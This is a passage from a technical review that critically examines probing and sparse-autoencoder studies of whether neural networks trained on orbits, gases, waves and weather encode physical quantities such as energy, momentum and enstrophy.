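On the real solar system, the frozen probe's correlation stayed above 0.85 for Jupiter and most of the inner planets but dropped to about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus, the correlation was about 0.8 with an average error of about 70%, so the probe tracked changes in the force but got its size wrong.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

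Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer on a small set of forces, and it produced a nonsensical law of gravity. They concluded that it lacked Newton's law, reasoning that a model whose knowledge was organised around Newtonian mechanics would generalise from a few examples to the right law.

Internò and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and measured how it changed the network. The weights of the first five blocks changed by less than 2%, while those of blocks 5 to 10 changed by about 10%. They compared the activations before and after with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 for activations with the same geometry and near 0 for unrelated ones. The score stayed near 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the more heavily changed ones. Among the neurons whose weights changed most, the best correlation with speed and with distance from the star dropped by about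 0.15, while the best correlation with mass stayed the same. The fine-tuned model also did badly on the solar system. For Jupiter, its correlation with the true force was about −0.9, which amounts to repulsive gravity.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning altered the representation a great deal. It is less certain that fine-tuning "erased" the physics, because a drop of 0.15 in a correlation is only a partial loss. Internò and colleagues' explanation also conflicts with the measurement. They suggest that the optimiser had no reason to preserve the star's mass, since every star in the fine-tuning data has a mass of 1. But mass survived fine-tuning, while the representation of distance, which any force formula needs, got worse.

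The 0.91 and 0.05 results also differ in both the training data and whether the weights were frozen. The linear probe was trained on 10,000 trajectories with a wide range of star masses, and the fine-tuned model on a small set with a single star mass. Fitting the linear probe to the small set and fine-tuning the whole network on the large one would separate the two effects. The last-layer result suggests that damage to the deep blocks doesn't fully explain the drop, because retraining only the last layer leaves the earlier ones intact and the correlation still fell to 0.65. The fine-tuning also used a learning rate of 0.001, which is high for a pretrained transformer, and a lower rate might have preserved more.

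For Vafa and colleagues, the narrow data are part of the test. If the examples fit several laws equally well, the law a model learns reveals its inductive bias, and a model with a strong bias toward Newtonian mechanics would learn 1/r² without seeing other star masses. The counterargument is that a few thousand optimisation steps on unrepresentative data can push almost any network away from what it had learned, so the result reflects the procedure as well as the model. Both points seem right to me, because they describe different properties. A linear probe can recover the force from a model's activations even if the model fails to use it when learning from a few examples.

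A third position in the dispute is that the original failure came from missing constraints in the transformer. Internò and colleagues attribute this view to concurrent work by Liu, Sanborn, Ganguli and Tolias, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). By their account, Liu and colleagues obtained Newtonian forces with an R² close to 1 after adding noise during training, restricting how far back the model looks, and having it predict continuous values.

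### The Taylor probe and four tests for an intermediate

When a network stores a nonlinear function of a quantity, the accuracy of a linear probe for that quantity depends on the function. If a network stores √E for an energy E that is uniform between 0 and 1, a linear probe for E still gets an R² of 0.96. If a network stores L² for an angular momentum L that is distributed symmetrically around zero, a linear probe for L gets an R² of 0, even though the network encodes the magnitude of L perfectly and loses only the direction of rotation.

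The Taylor probe of Kantamneni and colleagues would score 1 in this case. It uses canonical correlation analysis to choose weights for the powers of the quantity and for the activations so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. This makes it better at detecting that the activations contain some information about L, but a high score alone does not show which function of L the network encodes. Here, that function would not distinguish a clockwise orbit from an anticlockwise one. The fitted weights on the powers therefore have to be read along with the score.

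They developed the probe on a toy task. Each of 25 small transformers saw pairs (x, y) with y = wx for a hidden slope w, followed by a new x, and had to predict the new y. The larger ones encoded w linearly, a few encoded it as w², and the smallest often did not encode it at all. Including powers of w above the second added almost nothing. A network can also solve the task without computing w, since it can predict y₂ from one pair (x₁, y₁) as (x₂/x₁)·y₁ instead of (y₁/x₁)·x₂, where y₁/x₁ is the slope.

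For that reason they set four tests for whether a transformer really uses a method that involves an intermediate quantity I, meaning one that is neither input nor output:

1. The hidden states encode I.
2. Models that encode I better also predict better.
3. I explains almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. Replacing I by another value inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

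They count the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. By these tests, the transformers they trained on undamped springs appear to predict the motion using the matrix that maps position and velocity exactly from one time step to the next. The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction.

The tests transfer only partly to energy. In the toy task, larger models predict better and encode w better, so size alone could produce the correlation in the second test. The third test is a reverse regression, and a hidden state holds much more than energy, so failing it is only weak evidence about whether the network uses energy. That leaves the fourth test, an intervention like Liao and Cao's swaps.

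### World models trained on pixels

The networks described so far received coordinates or states. A model that receives only images has a harder task because it must infer where objects are. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model, with 15 million parameters, on recordings of simulated control tasks. The encoder turns each video frame into an embedding of 192 numbers. A predictor takes the embeddings of recent frames and the agent's next action and predicts the embedding of the next frame. The model is not trained to predict pixels or positions. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same embedding, so a second training term pushes the embeddings towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution.

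They fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the embeddings in three environments. In Two-Room, a dot moves between two rooms. In Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. They compared LeWorldModel with PLDM, another model trained from scratch on pixels, and with DINO-WM, which learns the dynamics on top of a frozen image model, DINOv2, that others had pretrained on about 124 million images. The table gives correlations between the probe's output and the true value:

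| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: agent position | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: agent position | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Cube: position of the arm's hand | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
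| Cube: rotation of the hand (yaw) | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
| Cube: joint positions | 0.706 | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.870 |
| Cube: joint velocities | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.852 |

Probes recover positions in the scene almost perfectly. In Push-T, a nonlinear probe recovers the block's angle well, and a linear probe does less well. Probes of LeWorldModel barely recover the hand's rotation in the 3D task, and the cube's orientation was hard to recover from all three models. The tables include only trained models, so they do not show how well probes would do on an untrained encoder. Probes could recover positions well even from an untrained encoder, judging by the random image model that Kutluozen and colleagues probed.

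Some of these probes look more accurate by correlation than by squared error. For well-calibrated probes, the reported squared error equals one minus the squared correlation, which implies that the targets have unit variance and that always guessing the mean gives an error of 1. DINO-WM's linear probe for the agent's position in Push-T has a correlation of 0.977 but a squared error of 1.888, so its R² is about −0.9, worse than guessing the mean. LeWorldModel's probe has nearly the same correlation but an error of only 0.052.

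Maes and colleagues interpret a gap between the linear and nonlinear probes as information that is present but entangled. For an angle, the gap can have a simpler cause. An angle jumps from 180° to −180° as an object turns past 180°, while a smooth encoding would go round a loop, for example by storing the angle's cosine and sine. Suppose an embedding stored exactly those two numbers, for angles uniform over the circle. The best linear probe for the angle would use only the sine and reach a correlation of about 0.78 (R² = 6/π²). A nonlinear probe could recover the angle almost perfectly by computing the arctangent. So a linear correlation of 0.75 to 0.9 for an angle is compatible with a perfect encoding, and probing for the cosine and sine would be a fairer linear test.

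In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) trained the predictor of a successor model to directly forecast the embeddings after one to five blocks of actions, instead of one step at a time. Linear and nonlinear probes gave opposite results on whether the new model encoded the block angle in Push-T better. The linear probe's correlation fell from 0.902 to 0.828, while the nonlinear probe's rose from 0.990 to 0.995 and its squared error fell from 0.021 to 0.009. Gao and Xu credit the longer forecasts with forcing the encoder to keep fine detail. That is plausible, but their ablations measure success at planning and do not repeat the probes.

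Better probe results also did not mean better planning. In Two-Room, a linear probe recovered position much more accurately from LeWorldModel than from DINO-WM, yet in the planning test that Gao and Xu report, LeWorldModel reached its goal 87% of the time and DINO-WM every time. Maes and colleagues suggest that the cause is the dynamics model or the planner rather than missing information.

The joint velocity row is the most relevant to energy and momentum. The encoder receives one frame at a time, and a still image does not show how fast something is moving, so LeWorldModel's linear correlation of 0.095 is expected. The nonlinear probe's 0.386 probably comes from regularities in the data, since a scripted arm tends to move at similar speeds in similar places. DINO-WM's 0.763 is more puzzling. Maes and colleagues attribute it to large-scale pretraining, but pretraining cannot add velocity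 information to a single frame. DINO-WM represents each frame with about 200 times as many tokens, and if the probe received all of them, it could much more easily have fitted regularities in the scripted motion or memorised episodes. Only LeWorldModel's predictor can compute a velocity, because it receives three consecutive frames in Push-T and the cube task, so a search for momentum or kinetic energy in such a model would have to probe the predictor's hidden states.

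## Probes of networks trained on fluids and other fields

A pendulum's energy depends on two variables, but a gas's energy is a total over a whole grid, and a network that predicts the gas has a separate list of activations for each grid cell. Internò and colleagues estimate this total with the summed probe described earlier. The probe applies the same linear map, w·h_ij + b, to the activations h_ij at each cell (i, j), weights each result by the cell's volume, and adds up the results.

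If all cells are the same size, summing w·h_ij over the grid is the same as applying w to the summed activations, so this is an ordinary linear probe on the sum. It has one weight per activation in a cell, however fine the grid, which helps when few simulations are available for training. Because the probe applies the same weights to every cell, it works only for totals of local amounts, and only if each cell's activations encode the local amount linearly. Mass, momentum and energy are all such totals. So is enstrophy, though probing it also requires each cell's activations to reflect the surrounding velocities.

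For U-Nets, the probe reads the bottleneck, the layer with the coarsest grid, so each local contribution is the energy of a patch of gas. For Fourier neural operators, it reads the last Fourier block.

### Three gas simulations

The simulations come from *The Well*, a collection of 16 physics datasets totaling about 15 terabytes that Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) assembled for machine learning. Internò and colleagues used simulations of a two-dimensional turbulent layer of gas that radiates heat away, the churning outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova explosion. On each, they trained four networks to predict the next state, froze the weights and probed for the total internal energy one step later.

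The best correlation was 0.83 for the radiative layer and 0.91 for the supergiant. For the supernova, no network got much above 0.2. A regression on the raw input fields reached 0.32 for the layer and 0.25 for the supergiant. The average percentage errors allow a comparison with the other readouts they tried:

| Readout | Radiative layer | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the raw input | 58.5% | 88.2% | 142.1% |
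| Linear probe on the frozen network | 36.9% | 18.2% | 140.4% |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 37.2% | 19.1% | 125.5% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 22.1% | 15.4% | 93.2% |
| Retraining the last layer | 32.5% | 23.4% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 41.2% | 21.1% | 18.3% |

On the supernova, the two linear readouts in the top rows do worse than always predicting zero, which gives an error of exactly 100%.

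Internò and colleagues conclude that physics becomes linearly readable when a network predicts well. The networks did predict the supernova badly, with errors of 0.30 to 0.40 on a scale where guessing a field's mean scores 1, against 0.20 for the best network on the layer and 0.02 on the supergiant. But the rule breaks down inside the supergiant experiment:

| Network | Layer: prediction error | Layer: probe error | Supergiant: prediction error | Supergiant: probe error |
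|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with ConvNeXt blocks | 0.20 | 36.9% | 0.02 | 18.2% |
| Classic U-Net | 0.26 | 42.3% | 0.09 | 25.6% |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.49 | 76.0% | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| Fourier neural operator, factorised weights | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.04 | 92.5% |

Both Fourier operators predicted the supergiant more accurately than the classic U-Net, but probes on them did barely better than always predicting zero. Probe performance here seems to depend more on the architecture, or the choice of layer to probe, than on the model's accuracy. The error bound discussed earlier does not predict this pattern.

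### The answer was in the input

The energy of the radiative layer is 1.5 times the total of the input pressure field P, so a raw-input baseline of the same form as the probe could give the current energy exactly. It would fit only five numbers: one weight each for density, pressure and the two velocity components, and a constant.

The target is the energy one step later, so this baseline would miss the change in the gas's energy over that step, which is probably small. Each simulation has 101 snapshots, and a gas that lost 90% of its energy over the 100 steps between them, by the same fraction each step, would lose about 2.3% per step. Internò and colleagues did not run this baseline, but its error should be a few percent, compared with 36.9% for the probe on the network.

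The baseline they did run had a separate weight for every input number but only about 900 examples, from nine training simulations. With some 70 times more weights than examples, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the data. The ridge penalty picks the set with the smallest weights, which need not treat all parts of the grid alike. So the gap between 0.32 and 0.83 mostly reflects the advantage of sharing weights across the grid.

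The supergiant result has the same weakness. Internò and colleagues take the probe's error, nearly five times smaller than the raw baseline's, as proof of "high-level abstraction", but pressure is an input there too, and the formula they extract from the probe consists mainly of pressure.

The results still support a more modest conclusion about how different architectures store their input. Because of its side connections, a U-Net doesn't have to keep the pressure in a simple form in its bottleneck. In the better U-Nets, the bottleneck evidently keeps enough of it for one fixed linear map to follow the total energy in new simulations. The energy was much harder to recover from the Fourier operators, although they received the same pressure. Probing untrained copies would show whether training contributed to these results.

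### The recovered formulas

Internò and colleagues then ran symbolic regression with the physical fields as inputs and the probe's output as the target. For the radiative layer it returned E ≈ 1.48·P, with a coefficient within 2% of the true one. They describe this as recovering the internal energy law.

The coefficient came from the probe's training labels, which were energies computed as 1.5 times the pressure. Any probe that fits these labels reasonably well will behave roughly like 1.5·P. The formula also describes the probe poorly. If the probe computed 1.48·P, its average error would be about 1.3%, but its measured error is 36.9%. Symbolic regression averaged away most of what the probe does, and the formula tracks the energy of new simulations because it is given their true pressure.

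For the supergiant, the formula was E ≈ 1.45·P + 0.42·ρv_r², where ρ is the density and v_r the gas's velocity towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for the kinetic energy of convection, and argue that it is valid because it has the units of an energy density. But the search heavily penalised formulas with inconsistent units, so the match in units cannot validate the term. The target, internal energy, also excludes the kinetic energy of bulk motion. The coefficient of 0.42 is close to the ½ in ½ρv_r², which makes the formula look like internal plus radial kinetic energy.

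The second term may just compensate for a pressure coefficient that is slightly too low. In an ideal gas with an adiabatic index of 5/3, ρv_r² equals (5/3)M²P, where M is the radial speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, so the term equals 0.70·M²P. At M ≈ 0.27 it adds 0.05·P, which brings the total to 1.5·P. Convection at around that speed would produce such a formula without any new physics. The formula therefore can't establish a real effect, though I would not rule one out, for instance from radiation in the star's envelope.

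### Were the conditions unseen?

The tests were meant to be out of distribution. They used nine unseen cooling rates for the radiative layer, three stellar phases for the supergiant, and 27 new supernova environments with different gas densities and metallicities (the share of elements heavier than helium, which affects how fast the gas cools).

The published descriptions of the data cast doubt on two of these. The radiative-layer dataset's Hugging Face page lists 90 simulations, apparently ten random starts for each of nine cooling times. If only nine cooling times exist, a test on nine unseen ones would leave none to train on. The Technical University of Munich's guide to the data, *the well*, gives the standard split as 72 simulations for training, 9 for validation and 9 for testing. Internò and colleagues used the same numbers to train the networks, fit the probes and test them. The errors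 on the standard test set (0.196, 0.242 and 0.500 for the two U-Nets and the plain Fourier operator) also nearly match their "out-of-distribution" errors (0.20, 0.26 and 0.49). Most likely the nine test simulations are new random starts at cooling times already in the training data. That is still a fair test on separate simulations, but an easier one than "out-of-distribution" suggests.

The mismatch for the supernova is larger. Internò and colleagues describe the collapse of a star's core, with velocities near the speed of light and an internal energy taken from a nuclear physics table. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *supernova explosion 64*, describes an explosion inside a cloud of star-forming gas. It lists one initial temperature, one density and one metallicity, and assumes a monatomic ideal gas, whose internal energy is again 1.5 times the pressure. The network again receives the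 pressure as input. If Internò and colleagues used this dataset, the supernova was no harder than the other two as a test of whether a probe can find the energy in the input.

### Why fine-tuning did well on the supernova

Fine-tuning the whole network on energy labels raised the supernova correlation from about 0.2 to 0.71 and cut the average error from 140% to 18%. Internò and colleagues consider this a false positive. In their view, the pretrained network had failed to model the explosion, as the frozen probe correctly indicated, and fine-tuning then overwrote the network with a new solution.

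The first half of that reading is convincing, since a good score after fine-tuning may come from the labels alone. If the energy is a multiple of an input, there was little to learn here. Fine-tuning a randomly initialised copy on the same 74 simulations would show whether the pretraining contributed to the score. If the copy also reached about 0.71, the pretraining contributed nothing.

The evidence that fine-tuning destroys what the model learned is weaker for fluids than for orbits. Internò and colleagues compared the activations before and after fine-tuning in the orbit experiment, but they report no such comparison for the fluids. Fine-tuning scored close to the frozen probe on the radiative layer and the supergiant, but its correlation on orbits was only 0.05. Fine-tuning a dynamics model therefore does not always cause the failure seen on orbits.

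The frozen supernova networks also seem to contain some information about energy. A nonlinear probe on frozen activations reached a correlation of 0.48, and retraining only the last layer reached 0.59. In a U-Net the last layer also receives fine detail through the side connections, so pressure could reach it even if the bottleneck had lost it. Separate linear probes for each time step reached 0.64, but each has its own constant, so together they can output the average energy at each time step without using the network at all. When every explosion starts from the same temperature, density and metallicity, the energies should follow similar curves, and the time step alone would predict them fairly well.

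Internò and colleagues also misdescribe the formula that symbolic regression found for the supernova, E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2). They call its scaling inverse and unphysical, but E rises with pressure and levels off at 0.35. Its slope at low pressure is 0.06/0.2² = 1.5, which matches the ratio of thermal energy density to pressure in a monatomic ideal gas. The match may be a coincidence, since 0.06 and 0.2 are rounded to one digit.

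### A wave whose energy the network did not encode

Internal energy is linear in the pressure, so it is an easy target for a probe, whereas the energy of a wave is a sum of squares. Liao and Cao simulated a one-dimensional vibrating field whose state is 32 numbers, the displacements u and their rates of change w. Its energy is the sum of ½w² + ½c²(∂u/∂x)² over the grid, where c is the wave speed, and stays constant as the wave moves.

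A linear probe for this energy had an R² of only 0.13 on the next-state network. The 0.99 in Liao and Cao's summary table comes from a different network, trained to output the energy, but the table puts it in the same row as the result of a swap on next-state prediction. The row therefore appears to support the paper's main claim, that the energy is readable but unused, when the energy was hardly readable in the next-state network. The text gives both numbers, and Liao and Cao sensibly conclude there that the next-state network never built a feature it did not need. But their statement that every system is decodable with an R² of at least 0.8 and yet inert on next-state prediction does not hold for the wave.

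The low score helps to explain the high ones. The wave's next state, like the LC circuit's, is a linear function of its current state, so a network can predict it without computing any squares. But the circuit has only two variables, and a few nonlinear activation functions are enough to approximate two squares by accident, whereas the wave has 32 variables. Suppose that 32 independent variables, each uniform on [−1, 1], contribute equally to the energy, and that the hidden units happen to supply the absolute value of k of them. By the arithmetic of the spring example, a linear probe then has an R² of 0.94 × k/32, so a score of 0.13 corresponds to k between 4 and 5.

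On this account, next-state training does little to make energy readable in either system, and the small systems score well because they are small. Probing an untrained network of the same width would test this. The probe for the wave's total momentum, the sum of the w values, had an R² of 0.99, but a linear probe on the raw input recovers that sum exactly.

### Kinetic energy in Poseidon

Liao and Cao also probed Poseidon, a fluid model pretrained by others. They read activations from the deepest level of its encoder, which has 768 per location, and from the decoder near the output. The inputs were 512 simulated trajectories of incompressible flow and a set of synthetic velocity fields that they had adjusted to be divergence-free, as incompressibility requires.

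| Quantity | Inputs | Layer | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | simulated flows | deepest encoder level | 0.916 |
| Kinetic energy | synthetic fields | deepest encoder level | 0.850 |
| Kinetic energy | synthetic fields | near the output | 0.936 |
| Total of the horizontal velocity u | synthetic fields | deepest encoder level | 0.998 |
| Total of the horizontal velocity u | synthetic fields | near the output | 1.000 |

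The total of u is the fluid's horizontal momentum, up to a constant density factor. This total is linear in the input, so those two scores show only that Poseidon has kept it linearly decodable.

Kinetic energy, the total of ½(u² + v²), is a better test. A linear probe on the raw velocities would score about 0 if flows in opposite directions are equally common, so the nonlinear layers must have contributed to the score of 0.916. Whether pretraining contributed is unknown, because there is no untrained copy to compare with. A probe on the squared velocities would recover the energy exactly, as it does for the spring, so it would score higher than 0.916. The probe on the activations had 768 weights but only 512 trajectories to learn from, so more data might raise its score.

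The swap experiments address the separate question of whether Poseidon uses this energy when it predicts. These probes do not include enstrophy, the other natural target for a swirling flow, but *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) looks for it in Walrus among the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### A kinetic-energy probe that steers a flow

The highest kinetic-energy score comes from a model built for control. Gallagher and Guglielmi (2026), in *Toward Goal-Agnostic Joint-Embedding Predictive Control of Partial Differential Equations*, simulated fluid in a square box, driven by a top boundary that slides sideways at an adjustable speed. An encoder turns each 21 × 21 velocity field into an embedding of 256 numbers, and a predictor forecasts the next embedding from the last four embeddings and boundary speeds. As with LeWorldModel, training does not require the model to reconstruct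 the field.

They froze the model and fitted a ridge regression from the predicted embeddings to the average kinetic energy. The regression had an R² of 0.989 on held-out trajectories. This energy is not conserved, because the moving boundary adds energy and viscosity removes it.

At each step, their planner samples 512 sequences of boundary speeds, uses the predictor to roll each one five steps forward, reads the kinetic energy from the predicted embeddings with the probe, and favours the sequences that come closest to a target. When the target was a fixed energy, the average error was 2.7% and the planner settled on a boundary speed of 2.49, where the correct one was 2.5. I find this more persuasive than the held-out R², because a planner that searches for the best-scoring sequence tends to find the places where the probe is wrong. In a second test, the planner had to follow three irregular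 target flows. Its late error in the velocity field was 0.022, against 0.047 for a planner that minimised the distance between embeddings, and it did better in all 30 paired runs. These results show that an outside program can read the energy from the embeddings and use it, but not that the predictor itself relies on it.

Gallagher and Guglielmi warn against extrapolating this result to flows with several actuators or a different topology. A single boundary that pushes in only one direction produces a narrow family of flows, in which the kinetic energy practically determines the whole field.

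The narrow family also makes a high probe score easier to reach. If the velocity field simply scaled with the boundary speed s, the kinetic energy would be proportional to s². With s uniform between 0 and 4, a probe that recovered only s would already have an R² of 0.94, as in predicting q² from |q|. The comparison is rough because the real flow also depends on the boundary's past motion and the fluid's initial motion. Still, 0.989 on this family is weaker evidence of an energy feature than the same score would be on varied turbulence.

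The probe also needs clean measurements. When Gallagher and Guglielmi added 5% to 15% noise to the observed velocities, the error in holding the energy rose from 2.7% to between 46% and 64%. With 5% to 25% of the grid points missing, it rose to between 60% and 85%, even though the encoder had trained on fields with far more of the grid hidden. They had fitted the probe only to embeddings of clean fields, and they suggest that corrupted measurements move the embedding out of the region where the probe is accurate.

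## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe can only detect a quantity that a researcher has already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a network's hidden states into a large set of components, called features, using no information about physics. The researcher then checks whether any feature matches a physical quantity.

### Training a dictionary on one layer

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the method to GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind with 36.7 million parameters. GraphCast predicts the global weather six hours ahead. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 activations per point at each of 16 layers. The procedure has five steps:

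1. Run the frozen network on 40 years of weather data and record the 512 activations h at every mesh point in layer 8. This gives 2.39 billion hidden states.
2. Subtract a constant b from h and compute a score for each of 4,096 features, as a weighted sum of what remains.
3. Keep the 32 largest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, a list of 512 numbers, and add up the results and b.
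5. Adjust the weights, the directions and b so that this sum comes as close as possible to h in squared error.

The set of directions is the dictionary, and a feature's score on a given input is its activation. Other designs skip the third step, keep every positive score, and add a penalty on the sum of the scores to the training loss. Both designs hold each direction at length 1. Without that limit, the penalty version could lower its loss by shrinking the scores and lengthening the directions.

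A probe searches for the direction that best fits the energy. A feature's direction depends only on what helps to reconstruct the hidden states, so a single feature that follows the energy closely is a more surprising finding than a successful probe. Finding no such feature is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent energy. A sparse dictionary suits things that are present in some inputs and absent from others, such as storms. Every state has an energy, and an autoencoder may spread it over many features that each cover part of its range.

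A sparse autoencoder also adds its own nonlinearity, which can create correlations that are absent from the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state contains only the position q and momentum p of the spring from earlier, neither of which correlates with the energy. Four features pointing along +q, −q, +p and −p reconstruct this hidden state exactly, with two active at a time. Their activations equal those of the four untrained units, and each has a correlation of 0.31 with the energy. A match between a feature and a quantity therefore needs the same controls as a probe, ideally a second autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of the network.

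### Weather features

As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette compared features from the trained GraphCast with features from a randomly initialised copy. Many features of the trained model rise and fall with a daily or yearly rhythm, but so do features of the random copy, so the rhythm comes from the weather data. The strongest features of the random copy mostly marked particular regions of the globe, while those of the trained model looked more like weather, such as tropical rainfall, dry ocean and daytime heating over deserts. They made this comparison by eye.

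One feature marks tropical cyclones. A classifier that used only this feature's activation found the mesh points inside cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), although only about one point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone. The network's best single activation scored 0.01, so the dictionary clearly isolated something that individual activations did not. MacMillan and Ouellette give no cyclone score for the random copy.

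Two other features follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so it may infer the ice from other variables. But any feature with a yearly cycle of the right phase would track the ice fairly well. A stricter test would subtract the average seasonal cycle and check whether the feature still responds to unusual years, such as the record Arctic low of September 2012. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they show only a correlation.

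None of the features they describe is a conserved quantity. They use conservation of mass only to check forecasts. They scaled the cyclone feature up or down by as much as 50% while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida over ten days, and the storm grew stronger or weaker accordingly. The forecast winds still roughly satisfied the equation for conservation of mass, except at the largest increase, which produced a runaway storm. This result is evidence about the later layers, which turned an altered hidden state into plausible weather.

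### Vorticity in the wake of a cylinder

Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features with a quantity closer to this subject. They studied MeshGraphNet, a network that predicts a flow on an irregular mesh by passing messages between neighbouring points. The flow was a fluid streaming past a cylinder, which sheds vortices into its wake. Their autoencoder had 1,024 features for 128 activations. They picked out the most prominent features, added up their activations at each mesh point, and checked whether the points with the highest totals were among the 10% with the strongest vorticity:

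| Points chosen by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| features with the highest variance or mean activation | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| features with the highest entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| length of the hidden state | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| main principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| chance | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The ratio of recall to precision implies that each method chose about 7.4% of the points, so even a perfect ranking would have an F1 of only 0.85. A score of 0.60 is decent by comparison, but little of it is due to the autoencoder. One of the sparse variants only ties with the length of the hidden state, a baseline that needs no dictionary, although Hu and Liu write that all their sparse variants beat the baselines. Fluid also shears strongly where it meets a solid surface, and the data include labels for the points on walls, so a baseline that chose points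 near the walls might do well too.

In a follow-up paper on the same kind of network, *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) found that 87.6% of feature activations are zero at any point and time, and that some features oscillate in pairs at the rate at which the cylinder sheds vortices. In one pair, the second feature lags the first by about 89°, almost a quarter of a cycle. They rotated such pairs to shift the timing of the predicted vortices.

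The spring's position and momentum also oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, and its energy is half the sum of their squares. If a network encodes an oscillation as a pair of features like this, the two together give its phase and amplitude, but neither alone gives the amplitude. A search for a single feature that stays constant along a trajectory would then find nothing. Hu and colleagues did not test any conserved quantity, and the cylinder's wake would be a poor test because fluid keeps entering and leaving and viscosity dissipates its energy.

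### Enstrophy in Walrus

In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for enstrophy in Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and 40 blocks, pretrained on nineteen kinds of physical simulation. They used one of the nineteen, a two-dimensional shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. They fitted an autoencoder to 2,816 activations from block 20 on 112 simulations. The autoencoder has 22,528 features, of which 32 can be active at a time in each patch of the flow.

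Summing each feature's activation over all 32 × 32 patches at every time step of a reference simulation gives one time series per feature. These series were compared with the enstrophy using Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85. The significance threshold was 0.30, the 99th percentile of the correlations obtained by shuffling the enstrophy series 100 times.

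By that standard the best feature is highly significant, but so are many others. About 10% of all features pass the threshold according to the main text, or 6% according to the histogram's caption, while only about 1% should pass by chance. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that correlation with enstrophy does not identify which features matter.

### Does the best feature follow enstrophy or time?

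The rank correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because enstrophy can only fall in this flow. With no outside force, its rate of change is −2ν∫|∇ω|², where ν is the viscosity and ω the vorticity, and this is never positive. Apart from numerical error, ranking the time steps by enstrophy therefore puts them in reverse chronological order, so a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy is the same as one of −0.85 with time. Total kinetic energy also only falls, so its rank correlation with the same feature would also be exactly 0.85. On a single simulation, the method cannot distinguish a feature for enstrophy from one for kinetic energy, or from any feature that fades as the flow calms down.

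The threshold of 0.30 has a related flaw. Features and enstrophy both change gradually from one time step to the next, and two such series often correlate by chance, but shuffling removes this gradual change. The published p-value implies a series of about 108 time steps, and at that length shuffled rank correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.10. Correlations between two unrelated random walks have a standard deviation of about 0.49, regardless of length. Drifting series can therefore pass by chance far more often than shuffled ones, which could explain why so many features pass.

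The threshold is also meant for testing a single feature, whereas 0.85 is the highest score among 22,528 features. If every feature were independent noise, the highest score over 108 steps would still be about 0.39. Since 0.85 is well above that, selection alone does not explain it. Selection does matter for a second ranking, apparently by the rate of change of enstrophy, where the best score was 0.50 against a threshold of 0.48. That threshold is also puzzling, because the spread of shuffled rank correlations depends only on the length of the series and should have been about the same for both rankings.

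When features were ranked over all the simulations together, the best score was 0.88. This score is harder to attribute to time, because simulations with more or sharper shear layers start with more enstrophy. A feature that responds to the boundaries between layers would rank the simulations correctly, and one could fairly call it a measure of enstrophy. Comparing different simulations at the same time step would remove the effect of time.

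Rosenfeld and Sonnewald may have made enstrophy harder to find by rescaling the activations to unit length before fitting the autoencoder. Doubling the speed of a flow quadruples its enstrophy, and if Walrus encodes some of that change in the overall size of its activations, the rescaling removes that information.

### Features that change their role

If a feature stood for a physical quantity, it should mean the same thing throughout a simulation and in different simulations. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared maps of the top features in three of them:

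| Simulation | Reynolds number | Schmidt number | Activation maps of its own top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (reference) | 10,000 | 0.2 | clearest patterns |
| 56 | 50,000 | 0.1 | fewer clear patterns |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.1 | no coherent patterns |

The Reynolds number is higher when viscosity is lower. The Schmidt number is the ratio of viscosity to the rate at which a tracer, such as dye, diffuses through the fluid.

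At time step 15, the features that ranked highest over all simulations behaved almost identically in simulations 50 and 56. One was active in the layers moving one way and another in the layers between them. By steps 40, 60 and 80, this similarity had mostly disappeared. Other features behaved consistently for longer within one simulation. Feature 1453 was active across a large central area of simulation 50 and drifted up and down over time, while in simulation 56 it was active in a similar area in the first snapshot and then disappeared.

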